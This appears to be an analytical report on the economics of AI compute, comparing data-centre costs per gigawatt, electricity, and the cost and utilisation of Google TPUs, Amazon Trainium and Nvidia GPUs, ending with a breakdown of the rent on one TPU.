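Some prices have begun to fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 in November as Anthropic returned chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. The companies behind the indices disagree with this account. Сизов reports that Ornn's head of markets told journalists that on-demand computing had dipped only once, after the American rule on remote access to chips, and that Silicon Data's head of research had seen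 no effect on demand. SpaceX's new price is still above every B200 index, so the cut may be one expensive seller correcting its price.

### From $30 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt

Published estimates of the cost of a gigawatt differ by more than a factor of two, partly because analysts count different equipment in the gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI's current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of power for all computing equipment. Switches and other equipment bring the total to 1.14 times the server power, so the earlier figure is equivalent to $38.6 billion in the new unit, and almost all of the apparent fall comes from the change of unit. If the gigawatt also includes cooling and losses, Epoch AI gives about $30 billion, because the same power then supports fewer servers.

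Bernstein's $35 billion covers the computing hardware, at $3.4 million per GB200 rack, and the physical infrastructure, at $2.5 million per rack. That implies about 5,900 racks, while Epoch AI's method gives about 6,600 for a gigawatt of computing equipment. At Bernstein's price per rack, 6,600 racks would cost $39 billion. The $4 billion difference is probably because Bernstein counted some of the cooling power in its gigawatt.

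Higher figures refer mostly to newer hardware. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia servers, expects a site using Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Of that, $32 billion is for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else. Nvidia has given a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thinks is a forecast for later generations of chips.

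Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, gave the highest figure, saying that it takes about $80 billion to "fill up" a one-gigawatt data centre. The forum user kenjackson quoted the remark, which doesn't itemise the cost, from a news article. Building Foxconn's Vera Rubin site and later replacing all its racks at the same price would cost $79 billion, so Krishna may have been including more than one generation of hardware, but this is a guess. His figure is well above every itemised estimate for equipping a site once with 2025 or 2026 systems.

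### A small bill and a long wait

Electricity is only about 7% of the site's yearly cost. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and losses add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion

Bernstein and Foxconn both estimate that electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre costs $1.3 billion a year. Bernstein assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its total matches the cost of drawing the full gigawatt all year. Even at that level, Foxconn expects depreciation on the hardware to cost six times as much as the power.

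A site without electricity earns nothing, however, and its owner still has to pay for the hardware. Capital costs on the one-gigawatt site are about $630 million a month, while doubling the price of electricity would add $590 million a year. A developer with its servers ready would therefore do better to pay twice the normal price for a year than to wait an extra month for a cheap grid connection.

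Money can't always shorten the wait for power. A gigawatt is about as much as Seattle uses on average, and a utility can't supply that much at one place without new lines, substations and often new power plants. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Bernstein called power a key bottleneck in 2025, when manufacturers such as Siemens Energy and GE Vernova were increasing turbine production. Phillips adds that regulators are becoming more reluctant to approve AI construction.

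Developers look for sites where they can get power soon, and many choose Texas and other states with plenty of natural gas and fewer permit requirements. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, started with its own gas turbines and plans to rely more on the grid later. Diesel generators can't power a large site for long while it waits for grid electricity, because American air-pollution rules could limit a gigawatt-scale set to a few hours' use a year without a major permit. Some operators may also agree to cut their consumption during the 1% to 5% of hours when demand on the grid is highest, in return for a connection they couldn't otherwise get.

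The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so chips two years newer can do roughly twice as much computation with the same power supply. A developer short of power may therefore prefer a chip that does more computation per watt, even if it costs more per operation.

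## How can a custom chip make computation cheaper?

Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) has almost the same peak speed as Nvidia's B200 and the same amount of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU costs about $5,000 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. The B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for around $35,000. Most of the price difference is the supplier's margin, though custom chips can also save money through simpler circuits, a cheaper network and fewer failures.

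### What the supplier keeps

Google designs the overall structure of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google at a gross margin of about 60%. If Nvidia sold the B200 at that margin, it would cost $16,000. So about $19,000 of the $23,000 price gap comes from Nvidia's larger margin, and $4,000 from the TPU's lower production cost. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, and Epoch AI's range for Google's price runs from $9,800 to $14,700. Nvidia's larger margin explains most of the gap at any price in that range.

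Amazon leaves its suppliers even less. Its chip design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, does much of the work on Trainium, and Amazon hires other firms for the physical design and packaging. Patel, Nishball and Chu report in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (2025) that Marvell designed Trainium2, ran late, and lost the next chip to a competitor, Alchip. Annapurna buys the components for most Trainium3 chips itself, so Alchip earns less on those chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Amazon pays about $4,000 per Trainium2, which has two-thirds of the H100's peak speed.

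### Circuits for one kind of arithmetic

A GPU can run many kinds of program. It has circuits that decide during a calculation what each unit does next, and caches that hold recently used data in case the program needs it again. TPUs have neither, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. Instead, a compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans every calculation and data transfer in advance.

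A TPU does most of its arithmetic in systolic arrays, which are grids of small cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. For example, to multiply the row (5, 6) by a 2 × 2 grid of weights, the chip first loads the weights into four cells, 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row.

The 5 enters the top row from the left. The first cell computes 5 × 1 = 5 and passes the result down. One step later the 6 enters the bottom row, where the first cell computes 6 × 3 = 18, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23. Meanwhile the 5 has moved right to the next cell in the top row, which computes 5 × 2 = 10 and passes it down. When the 6 reaches the cell below, that cell computes 6 × 4 = 24, adds the 10 from above and outputs 34, so the answer is (23, 34).

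The chip reads each input from memory once, uses it in every cell of a row, and passes the running totals directly from cell to cell. Moving data takes time and energy, so this saves a lot of both when the grid is large. Each grid in the TPU v7 has 256 × 256 cells and performs 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, 2026). Nvidia's tensor cores also multiply matrices, but in much smaller blocks.

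The arrays in Google's TPUs had 128 × 128 cells until Google enlarged them for the TPU v6e. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball of SemiAnalysis in *TPUv7* (2025), the v6e had twice the peak speed of the v5p and used much less power, although TSMC made both chips with the same process and on a similar area of silicon.

### A network with few switches

Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, switches connect every GPU to every other one. TPUs and Trainium2 chips instead link directly to their neighbours, as SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium2 Specifications Overview* describes.

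A TPU v7 rack holds 64 chips, wired as a cube with four chips along each edge. Every chip has six links, two along each of the cube's three dimensions. The last chip in a row links back to the first, so the row forms a ring and data can take the shorter way round. Engineers call this arrangement a 3D torus.

Links within the cube are copper, while the 16 that leave each of its six faces are optical, an average of 1.5 per chip. Optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones, according to *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on an earlier generation, so using copper for three-quarters of the chips' connections lowers the cost.

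The fibres run to optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre into another. An ordinary network switch uses more power because it turns the light into electrical signals, reads where each packet is going, and turns the signals back into light. Forty-eight optical switches can join 144 racks, or 9,216 chips. Google can also turn the mirrors to disconnect a faulty rack from a training run and connect a working one in its place.

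A cheaper network reduces a cluster's capital cost only a little. Nishball, Patel and Cheang calculate in *AI Value Capture* (2026) that paying 94% more for the network raises the capital cost of a comparable cluster by 10%. At that ratio, halving the price of the network would cut the capital cost by about 5%.

### Lower peak speed, fewer failures

Google has tended to give its TPUs a lower peak speed than Nvidia's chips because hardware that runs at its limit fails more often. Until recently, Google also used TPUs mostly for its own work, so it had less reason to inflate their advertised speed. Nvidia and AMD have a commercial reason to advertise the highest speed they can. Patel and colleagues report that, in tests designed to get the most out of the chips, Nvidia's Hopper generation reached about 80% of its advertised peak, Blackwell 70% to 80%, and AMD's MI300 series 50% to 70%.

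Failures are expensive because one broken chip can stop thousands of others. *AXLearn* (2025), a paper on Apple's training software, reports that a single hardware failure set back a job on 32,768 TPUs by 21 minutes. At $1.60 per chip-hour, that delay costs about $18,000. One such failure a day would waste 1.5% of the run, and one every three hours would waste almost 12%.

Early GB200 racks had serious problems of this kind. Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) that nobody had yet done a large training run on them, partly because the copper connections inside the rack were unreliable. Amazon designed some Trainium3 racks so that technicians can replace a network switch while the chips keep working, whereas the operator of a GB200 rack first has to move all the work elsewhere.

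### Peak speed per dollar

Epoch AI measures a chip's peak performance per dollar spent on the chip. If an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 counts as 1, Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.3 in late 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 and Google's TPU v6e 5.9. The same calculation gives about 5 for the TPU v7, which is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and costs Google $12,000.

These scores make the custom chips look better than they are, because the prices used for them include only what Google and Amazon pay suppliers. Those prices exclude the cost of the two companies' own design teams and any profit they would make from a customer, while the price of a GB300 covers Nvidia's research and profit.

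The measure also favors the GB300 in one respect, because Epoch AI scores each chip using the number format that gives it the best result. The GB300's improvement over the GB200 comes from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, which is more common in training, the two chips are equally fast, and the GB300 would score only about 1.5.

The percentage saving is also smaller for the whole site than for the chip alone. In the one-gigawatt model from the last section, the site costs about $80,000 per GB200 chip, including about $37,000 for the chip itself. A $12,000 chip with the same speed and power draw would be two-thirds cheaper, but the site's yearly cost would fall by only a third, from $17,800 to $11,800 per chip, because the building, electricity and other equipment would cost the same.

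Google's actual saving is probably larger than in this example, because Nvidia earns a margin on its processors, switches, network cards and cables as well as its GPUs, and Google avoids much of that too. Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU v7's total cost of ownership is 44% lower than a GB200's.

### The cost of a useful operation

For a training run, what matters is how much useful arithmetic a developer gets for its money:

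cost per useful FLOP = TCO per chip-hour ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

A chip's total cost of ownership (TCO) depends on who is paying. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* defines internal TCO as the chip's hourly cost to the company that designed it, and external TCO as the hourly cost to a customer, including the designer's margin. For the TPU v7, Google pays the internal cost and Anthropic pays an external one.

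In November 2025 Patel and colleagues used this approach to compare the TPU v7 with the GB300. They estimated that Anthropic paid Google $1.60 per TPU-hour, 41% less than the cost of a GB300, which implies about $2.70 per GB300-hour. The GB300 has a slightly higher 16-bit peak, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s against 2.3 × 10¹⁵ for the TPU. They assumed that the GB300 achieves 30% utilisation in training, a common rule of thumb. On those figures, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on GB300s would cost about $1 billion.

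The TPU needs only 19% utilisation to match that at Anthropic's price, or 15% at Google's own cost. Patel and colleagues thought both companies could reach 40%, because they have excellent engineers and the TPU's advertised peak is more realistic. The table shows the saving per useful operation at several levels of TPU utilisation, with the GB300 held at 30%.

| TPU utilisation | Google's saving | Anthropic's saving |
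|---|---|---|
| 15% | none | costs 27% more |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40% | 62% | 52% |

Anthropic would pay about $480 million for the billion-dollar run if the TPU reached 40% utilisation, and about $640 million if it reached 30%. So roughly $160 million of the saving depends on the assumption that the TPU will achieve higher utilisation than the GB300.

The choice of Nvidia chip for comparison matters almost as much. A GB300 costs more per hour than a GB200 but is no faster at 16 bits, so a developer that only wanted arithmetic for training would do better with the GB200. Anthropic's price per hour for a TPU v7 was about 30% below the GB200's cost. At equal utilisation, a TPU v7 would save Anthropic about 24% and Google about 39% compared with a GB200, rather than the 37% and 50% they would save compared with a GB300.

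Newer estimates give similar results for Google. Ibarra and colleagues put its cost for a TPU v7 at $1.03 per chip-hour in September 2026. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) puts the owner's cost at $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. If the Nvidia chips run at 30% utilisation, Google breaks even at 14% against the GB300 and 18% against the GB200.

Cost per FLOP is a poor measure of a chip's value for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate text during training, and the speed of that depends mainly on how quickly the chip can read its memory. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* reports that Trainium2 lags behind Nvidia's systems in many ways but offers a lot of memory bandwidth for its cost, which suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning.

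### What utilisation do developers get?

The saving depends only on the ratio between the two chips' utilisation. With the November 2025 costs, Anthropic's saving over the GB300 is:

saving = 1 − 0.63 × (GPU utilisation ÷ TPU utilisation)

For Google, 0.50 replaces 0.63. Patel and colleagues assumed 30% for the GPU and 40% for the TPU, a ratio of three to four.

Published measurements come from older TPUs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on predicting the performance of AI systems, reports that training PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, used 46.2% of the hardware's peak for useful work. The figure rises to 57.8% if it includes repeated work, such as recalculating results to save memory. Patel and Nishball report 41% for Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. Apple's engineers tested the same models on several kinds of chip, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent figure for Nvidia's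 B300.

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 H100 | 41% |
| Apple model, 150 billion parameters | 32,768 TPUs | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B (test) | 512 TPU v5p | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B (test) | 512 H100 | 47% |
| Llama 2 70B (test) | 1,024 Trainium2 | 25% |
| Qwen3 30B, mixture-of-experts (test) | 512 TPU v5p | 32% |
| Qwen3 30B, mixture-of-experts (test) | 512 B200 | 20% |
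| Beam | B300 | 21% |

The table shows the best result on each chip from Apple's tests, because the training software makes a large difference. Results for Llama 2 70B on the H100s ranged from 35% to 47%.

In these small tests, the TPU did about 1.5 times as well as the GPU, a bigger lead than Patel and colleagues assumed. If the TPU v7 had the same lead over the GB300 as the v5p had over the B200, Anthropic would save about 60%. But the v5p has the older 128 × 128 arrays, which are easier to fill than the v7's.

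The lead nearly disappears in the largest systems. PaLM's utilisation was slightly higher than that of Llama 3 405B, and Apple's was slightly lower. Similar ratios would save Anthropic 31% to 44%. These models differ in size and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the chip's effect. Apple attributes its lower figure partly to a limit on how much data it could process in each training step without harming the model.

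Beam's 21% was a steady-state figure. The average was 18% when the slow steps after each restart were included, so restarts reduced throughput by a seventh. The report counts only the parameters active for each token, which suggests a mixture-of-experts model like Qwen3 30B, and the result is close to Apple's on the B200. A utilisation of 30% may be too generous for Blackwell chips on models of this type, and it may be just as generous for TPUs.

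Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent tests of the TPU v7, though they measured serving rather than training. With many simultaneous users, the TPU processed about 5% more text per second than a B200. The two chips have nearly the same peak speed, so their utilisation must have been about equal. At most other settings the TPU was slower but usually still cheaper. The tests used new software that Google was preparing for outside customers, and Google and Anthropic have better software of their own.

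In Apple's tests, Trainium2 reached only about half the H100's utilisation. At that level, its performance per chip dollar would be 2.3 times the H100's, rather than 4.4 times. Apple's software may have been poorly tuned for the chip. Anthropic writes its own Trainium kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation as fast as the hardware allows.

Amazon expects hand-written kernels to raise Trainium3's utilisation above what the compiler achieves, from 43% to about 60% on ordinary models and from 20–30% to about 40% on mixture-of-experts models. Amazon made these claims at the chip's launch, and Patel and colleagues report them without testing them.

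### Rubin, Trainium3 and the eighth TPU generation

Nvidia's new Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour, about 50% more than a GB300. Its matrix circuits can do twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as Blackwell's. If the whole chip were only twice as fast as a GB300, each operation at peak speed would cost 24% less.

The gain is probably larger. Nishball and colleagues write that performance per watt more than doubles from the GB300 to Rubin, while power per chip rises from 1,400 to 2,300 watts. That would make Rubin more than 3.3 times as fast and each operation at least 54% cheaper. At the 2026 costs, Google saves about 53% by using a TPU v7 instead of a GB300 at equal utilisation. So Rubin may already match the TPU v7 at Google's own cost and beat it at the price a customer pays.

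Rubin's real competitor is the TPU 8t, which Google designed for training. According to Wccftech's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer*, Google states that a full 8t system has three times the processing power of an Ironwood (TPU v7) system and up to twice the performance per watt. If the two systems have about the same number of chips, an operation is cheaper on the 8t as long as each chip costs less than three times as much per hour as an Ironwood chip. Google hasn't published the 8t's hourly cost.

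Amazon's Trainium3 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. That is half the speed of a GB300, so at equal utilisation Trainium3 must cost less than about $1.19 per hour to be cheaper per operation. At 16 bits it is no faster than Trainium2, and the limit falls to about $0.62. A developer that trains in 16 bits would gain little from the new chip's extra arithmetic circuits, which only help with shorter numbers.

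### How many chips does it take to pay for the design?

A company that designs its own chip has to pay for development before it has anything to use, while a company that buys from Nvidia pays for development through the price of the chip. The company designing its own employs engineers for several years, then sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits, and produces test chips. If testing reveals a serious mistake, the company has to revise the design and pay for new masks. Amazon did two tape-outs of Trainium3, each with its own masks, because it buys the chip in two different ways.

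Software adds to the cost of a new chip because its designer has to write and maintain a compiler and libraries of kernels, while Nvidia's customers can use code that thousands of other developers have already improved. Apple built *AXLearn* to run on any chip but still needs separate kernels for each kind to get the best speed, along with specialists to maintain them.

Better software can save as much as a change of chip. Patel and Nishball found that software improvements raised utilisation of Nvidia's H100 in one benchmark from 34% to 54% during 2024. That increase cut the cost of a run by 37%. Anthropic saves the same percentage by switching from a GB300 to a TPU v7 at equal utilisation.

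Nvidia's customers also have to rewrite kernels for some new generations of chips, but many companies share that work. Kernels written for Hopper don't run on Blackwell. Rubin can run Blackwell kernels, but its successor, Feynman, will need many new ones, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

The fixed cost determines how many chips a company has to use before a custom design pays off:

break-even number of chips = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

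Google and Amazon don't publish the cost of designing a chip. Nvidia's operating expenses of about $9 billion in its latest quarter give some sense of scale, but they cover all its products as well as sales and administration.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a custom chip and its software. Each custom chip then costs $12,000, while a merchant chip costs $37,000. Either one needs another $43,000 of servers, network and buildings, which brings the totals to $55,000 for the custom chip and $80,000 for the merchant chip. If the custom chip does less useful work than the merchant chip, it replaces only part of an $80,000 installation.

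| Useful work per chip, compared with the merchant chip | Saving per custom chip | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25,000 | 80,000 |
| 85% | $13,000 | 154,000 |
| 70% | $1,000 | 2 million |

A developer with a single cluster of 208,000 chips, enough for the billion-dollar run, could recover the $2 billion fixed cost in the first two cases. In the last case it would lose most of that money, even though its chip costs a third as much as the merchant chip. The biggest buyers face much less risk because they can spread the fixed cost over more chips. Amazon has installed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, so $2 billion would come to about $1,400 per chip.

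Delays also reduce the saving. The TPU v6e came close to the H100's peak speed but arrived two years later, and the TPU v7 became generally available a year after Blackwell. Performance per dollar has improved by about 32% a year over the long run, so if a custom chip is a year late, the merchant chip that does the same work costs about $28,000 instead of $37,000. In the hypothetical case of equal work, the saving falls from $25,000 to $16,000 per chip, and the company needs 125,000 chips to break even.

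### When model designs change

Engineers have to choose a chip's circuits and network years before the chip trains its last model. If researchers change how models work in the meantime, the chip may no longer suit the new models. This risk is the main argument for GPUs, which handle a wider range of calculations reasonably well.

A systolic array works best when the matrices are at least as wide as it is. The compiler fills any empty columns with zeros, and the cells that multiply zeros contribute nothing. In attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, Meta's Llama 3 8B uses matrices with a dimension of 128, so at most half the cells in a 256-wide array can do useful work. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 64, which lowers the limit to a quarter. Ibarra and colleagues explain that GPUs lose very little at either size because they work on smaller blocks.

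Slower attention calculations can add little time to a whole training run. In Beam's pretraining, these calculations made up about 2% of the arithmetic, so running them at half speed would add about 2% to the run, and running them at a quarter speed would add about 6%. The added time grows with longer texts because attention takes a larger share of the arithmetic.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder for TPUs to run efficiently. They send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The choice depends on the text, so the compiler can't predict how much work each expert will get. TPUs are also slow at sorting the tokens by expert. Google's engineers found a way to avoid the sorting and to calculate while data moves between chips, which made that part of the model three to four times as fast.

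In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel all over the network. In a torus of about 1,000 chips, a message may need 16 steps to reach its destination. Amazon used a torus for Trainium2 but added versions with switches for Trainium3 because mixture-of-experts models had become standard at the frontier. Google kept the torus for its TPU 8t but gave its new TPU 8i, a chip for serving models, a different network with a longest path of about seven steps.

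A company that designs both chips and models can adapt each to the other. Google can choose model dimensions that fill its chips' arrays, and Anthropic was closely involved in designing Trainium2. Developers who download someone else's model, or want to try an unusual design, can't do this.

Apple's tests only weakly support the idea that GPUs handle new model designs better. The best utilisation on the TPU v5p fell from 68% with Llama 2 70B to 32% with the mixture-of-experts model. On Nvidia's chips it fell from 47% to 20%, a slightly larger proportional drop, though Apple used H100s for one model and B200s for the other.

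## Who trains on custom chips, and who keeps the saving?

Google and Anthropic are the only leading developers known to train their best models mostly on custom chips. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have also designed chips, but mainly for serving models to users. Google, Broadcom and Anthropic split the saving on a TPU, and Anthropic's share depends on what it would otherwise have paid for Nvidia chips.

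It is easier to start using a new chip for serving than for training. In serving, the model is finished, so engineers can tune the software once and use it for months. A faulty server spoils only some of the answers. In training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized while researchers keep changing the model. Patel and colleagues consider pretraining a frontier model the hardest job in AI hardware.

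### Google

Google trained every version of Gemini through at least Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. At the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and Epoch AI attributes the lead to TPUs.

Much of that capacity goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, slightly less than OpenAI's 1.7 million. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

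Production has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some of them to Anthropic. The whole shipment has the computing power of 2 million H100s, enough for nearly ten clusters the size needed for the billion-dollar run. The number of chips shipped rose about 65% in a quarter and their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU's power rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. A TPU v7 counts as 2.3, so Broadcom was probably shipping fewer old chips and the first eighth-generation TPUs.

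Broadcom works on that generation's serving chip, the TPU 8i, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, works on its training chip, the TPU 8t. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in June that he expected Google to use more than one supplier, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Tan, whose company competes with MediaTek, said the 8i was shipping ahead of the 8t by September, although MediaTek had started first, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

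Training may now be getting a larger share of Google's orders. In November the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 orders for the 8i by about a million chips, or 20%, and planned to order more of the 8t. TMTPost's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* reports that Kuo attributes the change to a shortage of parts and power, which Google wants to allocate to frontier research first.

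### Anthropic

Anthropic trains on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. It uses its TPUs mainly for training but also for serving, and Ibarra and colleagues expect it to be using more TPUs than DeepMind by 2029.

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to take up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them in finished racks from Broadcom for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, and rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud for $42 billion. In December Tan confirmed that Anthropic had placed a $10 billion order and disclosed a second order for $11 billion, according to Design Drifter's *Broadcom Reveals $21 Billion Mystery Customer* (2025). At $25,000 per chip, the two orders would cover 840,000 TPUs, about twice as many as Patel and colleagues expected Anthropic to buy.

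Fluidstack, a cloud company, installs and looks after the chips that Anthropic doesn't rent from Google. Two Bitcoin mining companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, supply the buildings, because they already had large power connections. Patel and colleagues explain that Google can take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data centre supplier, so it promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack couldn't. That promise is risky because a data centre lease usually runs for 15 years or more, while the chips inside may be useful for only four or five.

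Later agreements are much larger. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. In June, Tan put the same agreement at five gigawatts. By September he expected to deliver one gigawatt of the TPU v7 to Anthropic in 2026, five gigawatts of the 8i in 2027 and perhaps ten more in 2028. He expects Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

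The 8i is a serving chip, so most of the 2027 capacity may be used to serve users. But Tan also describes the TPU v7 as optimised for serving, and Anthropic trains on it. The 8i's extra memory could also suit the text generation in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic may also want its own chip, judging by the headline of The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Designing one would let Anthropic avoid paying Google's margin as well as Nvidia's.

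### Amazon

Trainium's best-known training customer is also Anthropic, for which Amazon built the New Carlisle site. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips have about the same combined peak speed as 930,000 H100s, which is less than half that of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. Amazon has been less committed to its own chips than Google has been to its own. It trained the first of its Nova models on a mixture of Trainium and Nvidia chips, according to its December 2024 technical report.

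Even at the low utilisation in Apple's tests, Trainium2 does more than twice as much useful work as an H100 per dollar spent on chips, so there is a saving to share, at least before counting the cost of servers and buildings. Amazon doesn't publish what Anthropic pays to rent the chips, so outsiders can't tell how the two companies divide the saving. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic, so they gain indirectly from any saving they pass on to it. Google agreed to own no more than 15% of Anthropic and to have no voting rights.

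Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025, is harder to judge as a training chip. Amazon's supply partners and the chip's performance at launch are well documented, but the price large customers pay for it is not.

### OpenAI and Meta build for serving

OpenAI developed its first accelerator, Jalapeno, with Broadcom, which began shipping it in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who has an interest in selling the chip, claims that it beats Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems at serving and can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. He made no such claim about training. For now, Jalapeno can reduce the cost of a training run only indirectly, by taking over serving from GPUs that OpenAI could then use for training.

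Meta's chip, MTIA, has a similar role. In September Tan described it as an accelerator for serving models and for recommendations, the calculations that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Besides Google, Broadcom has named three of its customers for custom accelerators, and its plans for them look like this:

| Customer | Chip | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TPU | 1 gigawatt | 5 gigawatts | perhaps 10 gigawatts more in 2028 |
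| OpenAI | Jalapeno | first shipments | 1.3 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts in total by 2029 |
| Meta | MTIA | first production shipments | deliveries begin on a 1-gigawatt order | 3 gigawatts in total by the end of 2028 |

Tan admits these plans could slip. Broadcom could ship more chips than it forecasts, but he isn't sure customers will have buildings and memory ready for them. If the deliveries happen on time, Anthropic will receive almost four times as much custom capacity as OpenAI in 2027.

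### Programmes that fell short

Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had abandoned an earlier serving chip after a small trial went badly, and had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022 instead. Meta was then testing its first training chip and hoped to train on its own hardware by 2026, but the chip Tan described a year and a half after the report was for serving and recommendations.

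Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. In June 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft had delayed the chip's successor by at least six months because of late design changes, too few engineers and high staff turnover. The successor, Maia 200, arrived in January 2026 and is designed for serving models. Microsoft and Meta have both made far fewer accelerators than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues expect Microsoft to earn mediocre returns as long as its cloud mainly rents out other companies' chips.

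Tesla tried to build its own training chip for Dojo, a supercomputer meant to train AI on video recorded by Tesla's cars. Elon Musk closed the project in August 2025, saying that it made no sense to divide Tesla's engineers between two very different chip designs. He wrote that Tesla's chips for cars and robots would be excellent for running models and good enough for training. In January 2026, he said that work on Dojo would resume.

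The three companies had different problems, but none had Google's steady internal demand. Google has used TPUs for more than a decade, first for search and advertising, so it could still use a weak generation of chips and improve the next one. Tesla needed far fewer chips, and a company that starts late has to match Nvidia's current product with its first or second attempt.

### Following the money on one TPU

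Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is renting 600,000 TPUs for $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. At their estimated rate of $1.60 an hour, a chip that Anthropic pays for around the clock brings in about $14,000 a year, so the contract would last five years. Because the total price and the hourly rate come from the same source, this calculation shows only that the estimate is consistent.

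Of that $70,000, about $5,000 covers making the chip and about $7,000 is Broadcom's gross profit. Broadcom's share is uncertain because Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives Broadcom's $12,000 price from the production cost and an assumed margin of about 60%.

Broadcom's accounts suggest the assumption is reasonable. Its chip business had a gross margin of about 70% in the quarter that ended in May 2026, and its finance chief at the time, Kirsten Spears, said TPUs have lower margins than networking products. Custom accelerators brought in about $6.5 billion of the business's $15 billion in revenue. If their gross margin were 60%, the rest of the business would need a margin of about 78% to bring the average to 70%, which fits Spears's description of networking margins as "very rich".

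Broadcom's revenue provides another check on the price. In the following quarter, custom accelerators made up 73% of its $16.7 billion in AI revenue, or $12.2 billion. Dividing that by 800,000 TPUs gives about $15,000 per chip. The true average is probably lower because some of the revenue came from other customers' chips, though the two quarters only partly overlap. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) puts the price of a TPU in a similar range, at $10,500 to $15,000.

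Google's profit depends on its own cost per chip-hour. The November 2025 estimates imply about $1.28, while Ibarra and colleagues put it at $1.03 in September 2026. Over five years, the rent on one TPU v7 would divide up as follows:

| Where the rent goes | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip, including memory | $5,000 | 7% |
| Broadcom's gross profit | $7,000 | 10% |
| Servers, network, building, electricity and finance | $33,000–44,000 | 47–63% |
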